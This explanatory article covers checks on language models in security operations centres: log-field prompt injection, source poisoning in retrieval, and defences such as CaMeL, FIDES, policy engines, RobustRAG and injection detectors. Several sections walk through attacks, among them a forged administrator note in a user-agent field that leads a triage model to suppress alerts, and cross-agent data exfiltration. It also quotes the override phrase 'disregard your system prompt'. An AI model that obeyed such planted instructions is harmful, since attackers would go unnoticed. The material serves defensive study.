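# Checking the prompts, sources and answers of language models used in enterprise security

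## How language models enter security work and where checks can be placed

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks, investigates alerts and responds to the real ones. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now help to sort alerts, summarise reports about attackers, write database queries and propose responses. Much of the text they process comes from attackers or from people unknown to the SOC, and a wrong answer can leave a real break-in uninvestigated. Organisations therefore check a model's input, the sources it draws on and its answers.

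### What a SOC does, and what it hands to a model

Security operations centers (SOCs) all follow roughly the same steps in the same order, according to Hubbard's *The Augmented Analyst* (2026). They collect data, detect threats in it, triage the resulting alerts, investigate the important ones and respond to real attacks. The data are mostly logs, the records that web servers, laptops, firewalls and login systems keep of their own activity. A central system, the SIEM (security information and event management), gathers the logs and runs detection rules over them, raising an alert when a rule matches. Junior analysts triage the alerts, deciding which are real attacks and which need attention first. Senior analysts investigate the alerts that remain and look for intruders that no rule caught.

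Nearly all the alerts are false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 review by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large SOC were linked to a true attack. The proportion will differ in other SOCs, but a rate of one in ten thousand helps explain why managers would like a machine to do the first reading.

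Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations and sorted the uses they described into 15 kinds, some already in use and some only imagined. For checking, the most important difference between these uses is who wrote the text the model reads. When a model translates an analyst's plain-English question into the SIEM's query language, it reads the analyst's own words. When it summarises threat intelligence (reports and data about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure), it reads long texts by outsiders. One SOC had a model examine more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filter, each probably written by an attacker. Using a model for response has the most immediate consequences, because its output can lock an account or cut a machine off the network. One security chief told the interviewers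 that a model already handles part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, where a single account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

Everyday use can be more modest. Singh and colleagues, as summarised by Ndichu and colleagues, studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest group, 31%, involved understanding, analysing or writing commands, and 22% involved drafting and editing text. In these cases a person reads the answer before anyone acts on it.

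Commercial triage agents remove that reader for some alerts. Microsoft documents an agent that examines each new alert of a supported type, labels and resolves those it judges to be false positives, and leaves those it judges malicious open for an analyst. The agent is in general release for emails that users report as suspicious, and in preview for some cloud and identity alerts. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a similar agent that looks up domains, web addresses and file fingerprints in a threat-intelligence database, gives a verdict with a confidence level, and ends its investigation early when an alert looks low-risk. Google said in June 2026 that its agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. A wrong "benign" verdict is the more serious mistake for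 these agents, because the alert may never get a second look, whereas a wrong "malicious" verdict wastes some of an analyst's time.

In the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which drew 444 responses, 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools (a wider class than language models), but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. In the 43% that used the tools without a defined workflow, whether anyone checks an answer presumably depends on who asked the question.

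### Why instructions and evidence mix

A language model takes in the developer's instructions, the analyst's question, the log entries and any documents as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a likely next token, then the next, until the answer is complete. The computation does not reserve one part of the sequence for instructions and another for evidence.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection, an attack on language models, with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers largely solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never executes the data. Language models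 don't separate the two in this way. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, and that designers should limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds.

Developers use special markers to label where the system's instructions, the user's turn or a tool's output begins, and train the model to give each a different level of authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these labels matter inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels, then trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, all labelled as user text. The classifier still gave passages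 in the style of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 2% for user text.

So style outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make a model leak data, the success rate also rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This result alone shows only a correlation. In a separate experiment, the researchers reworded forged reasoning to remove its characteristic style while keeping its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which suggests that style was a cause. The risk for a SOC is that a model may give a sentence in a log some of the deference due to an administrator because it sounds like an administrator's note.

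The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when attention was on the direct form, in which the person typing to the model supplies the rogue instruction. In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this form, an attacker hides the instruction in material that the model will read on someone else's behalf. An attacker who hides it on a web page has to hope that a victim's model opens that page, but an attacker can write directly into a security log. As Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, outsiders choose the contents of many log fields, including the web address requested, the username tried at a login page and the "user agent", a line where a browser identifies itself and anyone can write anything. The server routinely records all of these, so the request that carries the attack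 can also carry the instruction.

### How retrieval brings in more text

A model's training data ends at some date and doesn't include an organisation's internal documents. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents related to the question and the model answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name for a method that combined the knowledge stored in a model's parameters with an external store that it could search.

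Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, break the process into eight steps, which come down to this:

1. The user submits a query, q.
2. Software converts the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts every document in the collection in the same way and stores the results.
3. A retriever computes a similarity score between the query's embedding and each document's. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which approaches 1 as they come to point in the same direction.
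4. The retriever keeps the k documents with the highest scores. Many systems cut documents into passages first and rank those.
5. Software joins these top-k passages to the query, and the model generates its answer from the combined text.

When an analyst asks whether a domain is dangerous, three passages might score 0.86, 0.81 and 0.64. If the system retrieves only the top two (k = 2), the model does not receive the third, even if it is the only one based on an actual investigation. The score measures how closely a passage matches the question in topic and wording. A false page about the domain can therefore score as high as a true one, and an attacker who knows what analysts will ask can write a page to match. Planting false documents where a retrieval system will find them is called source poisoning.

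### One wrong verdict, step by step

Suppose an attacker sends a request to a company's public web server, trying to make it download a program from a domain the attacker owns. In the user-agent field, the attacker writes an instruction to treat the log entry as approved testing, worded as if it came from the SOC's administrator. The server logs the request, including the instruction, and a detection rule raises an alert about the download attempt.

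A triage model receives the alert and the log entry. It also searches for the domain, and the retriever returns a blog post that describes the domain as a harmless service for counting website visitors. The model answers "benign, suppress alerts". Software acting on that answer closes the alert and mutes later alerts about the domain.

The example is invented, but its first half has a close precedent. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how the security company's researchers put an instruction in the user-agent field of a web request. When a customer asked Google's Gemini Cloud Assist about the logs, the assistant processed the instruction and could show the customer a phishing link. In the second half, the model reads the open web, but some products search more narrowly. Google's triage agent, for example, consults a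 curated threat-intelligence service.

Whether a text is safe for a model to use involves three separate questions, which people often treat as one: whether it carries instructions, whether its author is who it claims to be, and whether what it says is true. The log entry shows that answering one question does not settle the others. It is an authentic record, because the server did receive those characters, but the note inside it carries an instruction, names a false author and makes a false claim. The blog post contains no instruction, but what it says about the domain is wrong today. Its author may be the attacker, or an honest blogger who looked at the domain two years ago, when somebody else owned it. A threat report that quotes a malicious instruction in order to warn about it has a genuine author and true content, yet a program that looks for instructions may well flag it.

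A digital signature can show that a threat-intelligence feed comes from its stated publisher and was not altered in transit, but it does not show that the entries are accurate. Ndichu and colleagues note that the quality of entries varies considerably between sources and that feeds often lag behind active campaigns. An authentic feed may therefore contain nothing about a domain that an attacker registered last week.

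### Three places for a check

Before text reaches the model, a SOC can run it through a detector, a program that scores text as safe or as a prompt injection (vendors often call it a guardrail). The SOC can also leave out fields that the task does not need. Dropping the user-agent field would stop the note in the example even if nobody recognised it as an attack, but it would also remove information that sometimes reveals an attacker's tools.

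The next place for a check is the system's choice of sources. The SOC can restrict the search to publishers it has vetted, prefer recent material, or require a second, independent source before accepting a "harmless" verdict. A detector doesn't help here because the blog post contains nothing it would flag.

The last place for a check is between the model's output and its use. Software or a person can compare the verdict with the evidence, and a policy engine, ordinary software that applies fixed rules to proposed actions, can block a model from muting alerts of a certain severity. In the Gemini case, Google made its repair here by no longer displaying clickable links in log summaries. Pandey and Bhujang propose that the model cite the specific fields that support any benign verdict. They also tried restricting the model to a short list of permitted answers, but their results, covered in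 a later section, show the limit of this approach. The model has already read the forged note when it picks from the list, and "benign" is one of the permitted answers.

| Step in the example | Check that could stop it | What could still get past |
|---|---|---|
| The log entry delivers an instruction | Detector; removal of unneeded fields | An instruction that passes for an ordinary note, or sits in a field the model needs |
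| The search returns the false blog post | Approved sources; a second independent source | An approved source that is wrong or out of date |
| The model answers "benign" | Comparison of the answer with the alert, the log entry and the retrieved text | An answer that the false blog post really does support |
| Software suppresses the alerts | Policy engine; an analyst's approval | An action the rules allow; approval by an analyst who trusts the model and does not look |

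The third row needs more explanation. Many tools that check answers measure groundedness, the degree to which the sources given to a model support its claims. In the example, the blog post describes the domain as harmless and the model repeats this, so that claim is well grounded. A groundedness check would flag it only if the check also considered the log entry, which clearly shows the attempted download.

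### Counting a check's mistakes

In a hypothetical example, a detector screens 1,000 log entries, 10 of which contain a planted instruction. It flags 9 of those 10, along with 20 harmless entries.

- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 20 / 990, or about 2%.
- The **false-negative rate** is the share of attacks that it misses: 1 / 10, or 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are attacks: 9 / 29, or about 31%.

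Of the 29 flags, 20 are wrong, or 69%. Readers may confuse this figure with the 2% false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that are flagged.

The gap widens as attacks get rarer. If the same detector checks 100,000 entries containing the same 10 planted instructions, it still catches 9 but also flags about 2,020 harmless entries, so precision drops to 0.4%. That rate of one attack in ten thousand entries matches the proportion of true attacks that Yang and colleagues found among alerts. Statisticians call overlooking this effect the base-rate fallacy, and Ndichu and colleagues trace its application to intrusion detection to work by Axelsson more than two decades ago. Precision measured on a test set that is half attacks is therefore a very poor guide to precision on a live log.

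"Positive" also means different things in different tools. For a detector, it is a text that looks like an injection, while for alert triage it is an alert that looks like a real attack. The verdict "benign" in the running example is therefore a false negative, even though the triage software would file the alert under "false positive". Changing the threshold at which a tool raises a flag usually reduces one type of error but increases the other. SOCs have spent years trying to cut false positives, and the practitioners who spoke to Thurner and colleagues now worry more about the false negatives that come with handing work to a model.

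## What system design can guarantee

A program that looks for attacks will miss some, and a SOC can't know in advance which. Some engineers therefore follow David C's recommendation and design the software so that a fooled model can do little damage. The security of such a design depends on what each component reads and which components may act. These restrictions work well for limiting the system's actions, but poorly for ensuring that the model's verdicts are correct.

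### A planner that never reads the evidence

These designs are for agents, meaning language models that can call tools, such as a program that fetches a log, sends an email or locks an account. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model can call tools but reads only the user's request. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of the latest email that an employee reported as suspicious:

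1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
2. The controller does so, without showing the email to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model reads the email and writes one, which the controller stores as VAR2.
4. The privileged model, which knows only that VAR2 exists, tells the controller to display it to the analyst.

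The privileged model never reads the email, so it can't follow any instructions in it. Willison lets the controller pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only after checking that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories.

The pattern depends on the user's request being trustworthy, so an analyst who pastes a log line into the request defeats it. It also depends on programmers never letting untrusted text reach the privileged model by mistake. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because it is so complicated to build. It does seem to work against the attacks it was meant for. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested one model against injections that reworded a request for secret data. The injections succeeded 21.2% of the time with no defence, 38.8% when the untrusted text had its own input channel, and 32.5% against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model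 to resist. None succeeded when the system used a planner and a separate reader.

### CaMeL's labels on data

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in the pattern in 2025. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to read the notes, extract the address and send the document. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the plan hasn't changed.

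Their remedy is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". As Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), it works like this:

1. The privileged model reads the request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. Where a line needs a fact from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it.
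3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a set of rules. One rule might be that an email may go out only to a trusted recipient.

Bob's address came from the notes, so it is untrusted. The system stops and prompts the user unless the address matches one the user already trusts. *CapLite* (2026) instead closes the same gap by tying the values in each tool call exactly to the user's request.

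*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control-flow integrity" for part of what CaMeL guarantees. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the values that earlier tools return. A system has control-flow integrity if it always follows a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan the system takes, but it can't add a new branch.

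With these defenses, somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and the system completes fewer tasks. The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which some of the material contains planted instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a bigger loss on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment where several agents share the work. CaMeL lowered the success rate there by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

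Most of the failures happened because the planner set the plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can call another tool, while a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that the planner foresaw. In some runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, which the program then used as if it were the data requested. This would probably hurt security investigations more than most work, because each finding tends to determine where the analyst looks next.

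The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained an instruction to send the same data to an outside email address. The first two agents handled that text as data. The orchestrator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user and also emailed the data to the outside address.

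They prove that this weakness is general when agents can freely pass what they read into each other's instructions. Their fix gives each message a separate compartment for untrusted values, which the receiving agent's planner can't read. In 949 attack cases per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a CaMeL agent at each position, and zero with the fix. A SOC that chains a log-reading agent to a response agent would need a similar fix.

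These designs are rarely used. SC Media reported in 2026 that no production-grade version of CaMeL existed, and that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent, had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, an experimental system related to CaMeL that Microsoft has released as an optional part of its toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private, and doesn't require a complete plan in advance. It also keeps a running label for everything the agent has read, using the most restrictive label so far. In Microsoft's example, an instruction planted in a public bug report leads an agent to try to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file, but then marks the session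 as private and blocks the tool that posts public comments. By default, FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a quarantined one, as Willison suggested. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* reports a second experimental version, which users have to switch on, in the command-line edition of GitHub Copilot.

If the main model reads untrusted text directly, everything that follows in the session counts as untrusted. A SOC agent would do this as soon as it read its first log entry, and after that it could not use any tool that rejects untrusted content.

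### Limiting what the model can fetch and do

Two simpler measures restrict what the model can reach without changing the model itself. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* covers guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three AWS specialists. They advise companies to apply the user's permissions when the software retrieves documents, before any text reaches the model. If a person can't open a record through the normal application, an agent working for that person shouldn't be able to fetch it either. Instructing the model to withhold the record is no substitute, because an attacker can write prompts that get the model to disclose it anyway.

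This design guarantees secrecy, because nobody can trick a model into revealing a document it never received. The guarantee holds only if the permissions are right and the retrieval software uses the analyst's identity rather than an account that can read everything. By design, some questions go unanswered because the answer is in a record the analyst isn't allowed to see. Companies can do this with the access system they already have, though the guidance is only a recommendation and isn't evidence of how many SOCs follow it.

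Labels can extend the same idea to what the model writes. In Microsoft's scheme, if Alex and Priya may read one document and Alex and Marco may read another, a summary of both may go only to Alex.

The other measure is a policy engine that denies every tool call unless a rule permits it. Rittenhouse and Johnson call this the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. AWS sells one and describes it in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, and administrators write rules in Cedar, a language for permissions, to set which calls may pass and on what conditions. A rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. If the rules would deny a tool in every case, the gateway leaves it off the list that the agent sees.

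In a SOC, one rule might let an agent cut laptops off the network but not servers, and another might forbid it from suppressing high-severity alerts. Such rules can combine the user's identity with the choice of machine to isolate. The identity comes from a signed login token, which the model can't alter. The model chooses the machine, so the rule has to restrict that choice to safe values.

The engine enforces the rules as written, including any mistakes. In an AWS example, a discount excludes limited-edition products until an administrator adds a condition that limits the exclusion to orders above 200 units. The longer rule looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar comes with a tool that turns rules into mathematical formulas and can prove that a new version permits more than the old one. The tool can also catch rules that permit everything or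 nothing, but it can't determine whether the SOC was wise to permit server isolation.

The guarantee also covers only tool calls that pass through the gateway, and default denial will block legitimate actions that nobody thought to permit. Of the designs described so far, though, this is the easiest for a SOC to buy. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the product's release to 3 March 2026.

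### Outvoting false documents

None of these rules helps against a false web page that every analyst is allowed to read. Planting such material, known as data poisoning, is a popular research subject. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a review of RAG security research by Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), reports that data-poisoning attacks made up 28.4% of the literature, nearly twice the share of general defence frameworks.

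*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, one of a family of defences that offer a mathematical guarantee about the model's answer. Ordinary RAG gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so one poisoned passage can change how the model treats the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage, whether it contains a lie or an instruction, can therefore corrupt only the answer based on it.

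The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. Suppose a SOC asks whether a domain is malicious or harmless, and the software retrieves ten passages, three of them planted by an attacker. The seven clean passages produce six votes for "malicious" and one for "harmless", which comes from an outdated blog post. At worst, the three planted passages all produce votes for "harmless", so the correct answer still wins by at least 6 to 4, whatever those passages contain.

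In general, the result is safe if the winner's lead among the clean passages is larger than the number of poisoned passages. Here the lead is 6 − 1 = 5 and there are 3 poisoned passages, so the result is safe. Because the total stays at ten, each additional poisoned passage replaces a clean one and adds a vote for the attacker.

| Poisoned passages out of ten | If all clean passages agree | If one clean passage disagrees |
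|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lead of 7: guaranteed | Lead of 5: guaranteed |
| 4 | Lead of 6: guaranteed | Lead of 4: no guarantee |
| 5 | Lead of 5: no guarantee | Lead of 3: no guarantee |

So the guarantee fails at five poisoned passages even in the best case, and at four if a single clean source is wrong. Passages that don't mention the domain weaken it further, because they take up places without adding to the lead. This is a particularly serious problem for security questions, because if an attacker registered the domain last week, the attacker's own pages may be the only ones about it.

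Voting needs a fixed set of answers. For free text, RobustRAG can collect the keywords in each separate answer, keep those that appear in enough of them, and have the model write a final answer from those keywords alone. It counts a keyword once per answer, so repeating a lie within one passage doesn't give it more weight. A second method adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next word. No probability can exceed 1, which limits how much any one passage can add to a word's total.

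Xiang and colleagues tested ten passages, one of them poisoned. On multiple-choice tests, they could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of questions, even against an attacker who knows the whole system and can write anything in that one passage. On two sets of short-answer questions, the figure was 26–38%. The results were better against actual attacks, of which at most 15% succeeded. Without an attack, accuracy barely fell in most of the question-answering tests, and answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The models, such as Llama 2, are old now, but the voting argument doesn't depend on the model.

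These percentages describe a set of test questions, and calculating them required knowing which passages were clean and what the right answers were. An analyst with a live alert knows neither, so RobustRAG can't certify an individual verdict as safe. It also doesn't yet handle questions that require combining facts from several passages, which is a large part of threat-intelligence work.

Later methods relax some of this. *ReliabilityRAG* prioritizes more reliable documents, but its guarantees still assume a limit on how much the attacker can corrupt. *PRA-RAG* (2026) bounds how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of an answer. All three appear to be research methods so far, with no well-documented use in a SOC.

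### A wrong verdict that breaks no rule

Consider again the alert whose log entry contains a forged administrator's note. An analyst asks a CaMeL-style agent to triage it. The planner, having read only the request, might write this program:

```
entry = get_log_entry(alert)
verdict = quarantined_model("benign or malicious?", entry)
if verdict == "benign":
    suppress(alert)
else:
    escalate(alert)
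```

The forged note reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools. The note causes that model to return "benign", so the program takes its first branch and suppresses the alert. The planner wrote every step in advance, so control-flow integrity holds throughout, even though the attacker gets the result he wanted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation.

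If a SOC added a rule that only a trusted verdict may suppress an alert, its analysts would have to read the alerts themselves again. Each verdict comes from a log entry that an outsider partly wrote, so the system would never trust it and would either refuse the suppression or send it to an analyst. Nearly all alert triage requires untrusted text to drive an action, which Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem for these defences. Their example is an assistant that reads an email and adds a meeting to the calendar if the sender asks for one.

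Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a stronger theoretical guarantee, due to Garby and colleagues, under which changes to untrusted input can't alter the system's actions or outputs, except by stopping it from finishing. This would prevent branch steering, but it would also make the system useless for triage, where the verdict has to depend on the log.

Summaries have even less protection. In Willison's pattern, the controller shows the analyst whatever the quarantined model wrote, including anything the attacker inserted. The CaMeL paper states outright that the system doesn't try to prevent misleading text. Microsoft advises developers to do without FIDES where "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action". This is sensible for many assistants, but a wrong answer in a SOC can leave an intruder in the network for weeks.

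RobustRAG does deal with answers, but it needs several independent sources. It could help with the false blog post about the domain if enough accurate pages exist, but not with the log entry, because there is only one and the attacker wrote part of it.

Design can still limit the harm from a wrong verdict. Besides protecting high-severity alerts with a rule, a SOC could let a verdict raise an alert's priority but never lower it, so that fooling the model would only create extra noise. However, the SOC would then lose most of the time the model saves, which comes from closing false alarms without human review.

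### Attackers who know the design

The figures for these designs mostly come from fixed sets of attacks, many written before the designs existed. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the same method once made defences inside the model look strong, until attackers adapted and broke most of twelve such defences more than 90% of the time. Models are also getting better at resisting the fixed attacks. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no added defence, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL gives that model any extra protection.

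Narisetty and colleagues therefore attacked one such defence, Progent, using knowledge of how it works. Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules. The check is ordinary software, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task in response to what the tools return. The attack targeted this model with planted text that described the malicious action as harmless, pre-authorised and necessary, in the hope that the model would permit it.

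The study used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the rule writer, and the whole study was repeated three times on three AgentDojo applications.

| Application | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

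So Progent withstood the attacks, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to about 27%, and each task took roughly 15 times as many model calls.

The result is encouraging but weak evidence, as Narisetty and colleagues stress. Their gentler wording may have been less persuasive to the agent, in which case the low figure is due as much to a poor attack as to a good defence. The workspace tasks don't test the defence, because the small model ignored the planted instructions there even without protection. The team works for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own tools on this kind of defence. They didn't try an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow. That is the obvious attack to try in a SOC, because a triage agent needs permission to close alerts.

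An attacker could get around a sound policy engine if the labels are wrong. All the label-based designs rely on somebody having marked each source correctly, and FIDES treats a tool as trusted if the developer forgot to label it. The software itself can also assign a wrong label. Suppose a program sets "safe" to true and changes it to false only if a log contains a warning. If the attacker keeps the warning out of the log, "safe" stays true, and CaMeL's interpreter may still label it as trusted although the attacker decided its value. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two ways to leak information through similar side effects.

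The other is human approval, which most of these systems fall back on when a rule blocks an action. Willison expects people who see many such requests to click "OK" as fast as they can, and an attacker can word the planted text to persuade the approver as well as the model. Under the guidance from Rittenhouse and Johnson, a person reviews every high-impact action, however confident the model is. If that person relies on the model's summary, the attacker may have influenced what it says. Microsoft suggests that the approval window show where the untrusted data came from, which would give the analyst something to check that the model didn't write.

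## Laboratory tests of programs that screen prompts

Good system design limits what a fooled model can do, but the planted text still reaches the model that reads the evidence. A detector is meant to catch that text before the model reads it. It is the easiest defence to add, because neither the model nor the rest of the software has to change. In laboratory tests, some detectors work very well on text that resembles their training examples, but good results on one kind of text don't reliably predict results on another.

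### From a score to a decision

Most detectors are small language models that output a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. Developers take a general model, such as Microsoft's DeBERTa, and train it on thousands of texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. Training adjusts the model until it scores attacks close to 1 and harmless texts close to 0. Developers don't give the model a definition of an injection, so it learns whatever patterns separate the two groups, including accidental ones.

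Somebody then has to choose a threshold. Texts that score above it count as attacks, and the software blocks them or sends them to a person. Many detectors come with a default threshold of 0.5. Another method is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable, say 1%, and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of harmless texts exceed. A third is to maximise F1, which combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of attacks caught:

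F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72.

Shire and Kim (2026) used the F1 method in *PIDS-Bench*. They trained three detectors on 27,093 texts, then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 on 3,989 other texts. They trained the DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random starting point. The five versions performed about equally well, but their best thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. A threshold therefore applies only to the trained copy of the detector it was set for, and a SOC that installs an update should set it again.

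The length of a text also affects detection, because many detectors can process only 512 tokens at a time. Some split a longer text into pieces, score each piece and use the highest score. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors according to their documentation, and most did not process anything past their limit. These detectors would leave the end of a long log entry unchecked.

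### Ten attacks in ten thousand texts

The amount of work a detector creates depends on the base rate, the share of texts that are attacks. Suppose a SOC screens 10,000 texts a day, 10 of them attacks, with a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. Each day it raises 9 true alarms (90% of 10) and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is about 8%.

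If an analyst spends five minutes on each flag, reviewing the day's flags takes nine hours. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for even half of the flags to be correct.

Shire and Kim calculated the same effect for their detectors. With 9 harmless texts for every attack, the DeBERTa detector had a precision of 89%. With 999 harmless texts for every attack, the ratio in the example above, its precision fell to 7%.

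Catching the last few attacks can add many false alarms. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, tested their company's detector, Gate, on 12,111 texts from 16 public collections. At one threshold it caught 95.4% of attacks with 1.0% false positives, and at a lower threshold it caught 98.9% with 4.2% false positives. In the example SOC, the lower threshold would catch about one more attack every three days and add about 320 false alarms a day.

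False alarms also accumulate within a single task. If the detector flags 1% of harmless tool outputs at random and an agent reads 20 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. If it deletes the flagged text, nobody spends five minutes on the alarm, but the triage model loses a piece of evidence. An attacker could also exploit deletion in a SOC by adding an obvious injection to an incriminating log entry, which might be enough to keep the model from reading the entry.

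### Security text that resembles an attack

The example assumes that false alarms fall evenly across all harmless text. They don't, and Shire and Kim built their benchmark partly to show where they fall. They tested seven detectors: the three they had trained, two existing injection detectors and two general safety classifiers. Besides an ordinary test set, they used five stress sets:

- 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble instructions
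- 405 attacks disguised with character tricks, such as replacing letters with digits
- 2,000 medical, legal, financial and programming texts, half of them attacks
- 1,998 reformatted texts, some of them wrapped in JSON, a format that many logs use
- 2,297 texts for comparing six types of attack

On the ordinary test, the DeBERTa detector had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts. But it flagged 31% of 872 harmless security-related prompts from public collections, and 48% of 600 others that the researchers had written to be difficult. Mislabelled prompts can't explain much of this, because a second person who labelled 200 of the prompts without knowing the first person's labels disagreed about only one.

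Shire and Kim then looked for a threshold that would give an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the public security-related prompts, which is still a generous limit. None of their three detectors met both targets at any threshold. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest average false-positive rates were 23% for DeBERTa, 24% for a detector that counts words, and 28% for DistilBERT, another small language model. In one DeBERTa run, about a third of all the harmless stress prompts scored above 0.9. A threshold high enough to let them through would also let through many attacks.

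The existing detectors had different weaknesses. ProtectAI v2, a widely tested open detector, flagged only 8% of the public prompts but 41% of the specially written ones. Its F1 on the ordinary test was 0.90. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10% of the public prompts but caught only 37% of the attacks in the ordinary test.

Vocabulary explains some of the false alarms. In the word-counting detector, the words "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" all pushed the score towards "attack". The detector gave a score of 0.72 to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky, and 0.85 to a request for help writing instructions that resist hijacking. The larger detectors may rely on similar cues, but nobody has confirmed this by examining them.

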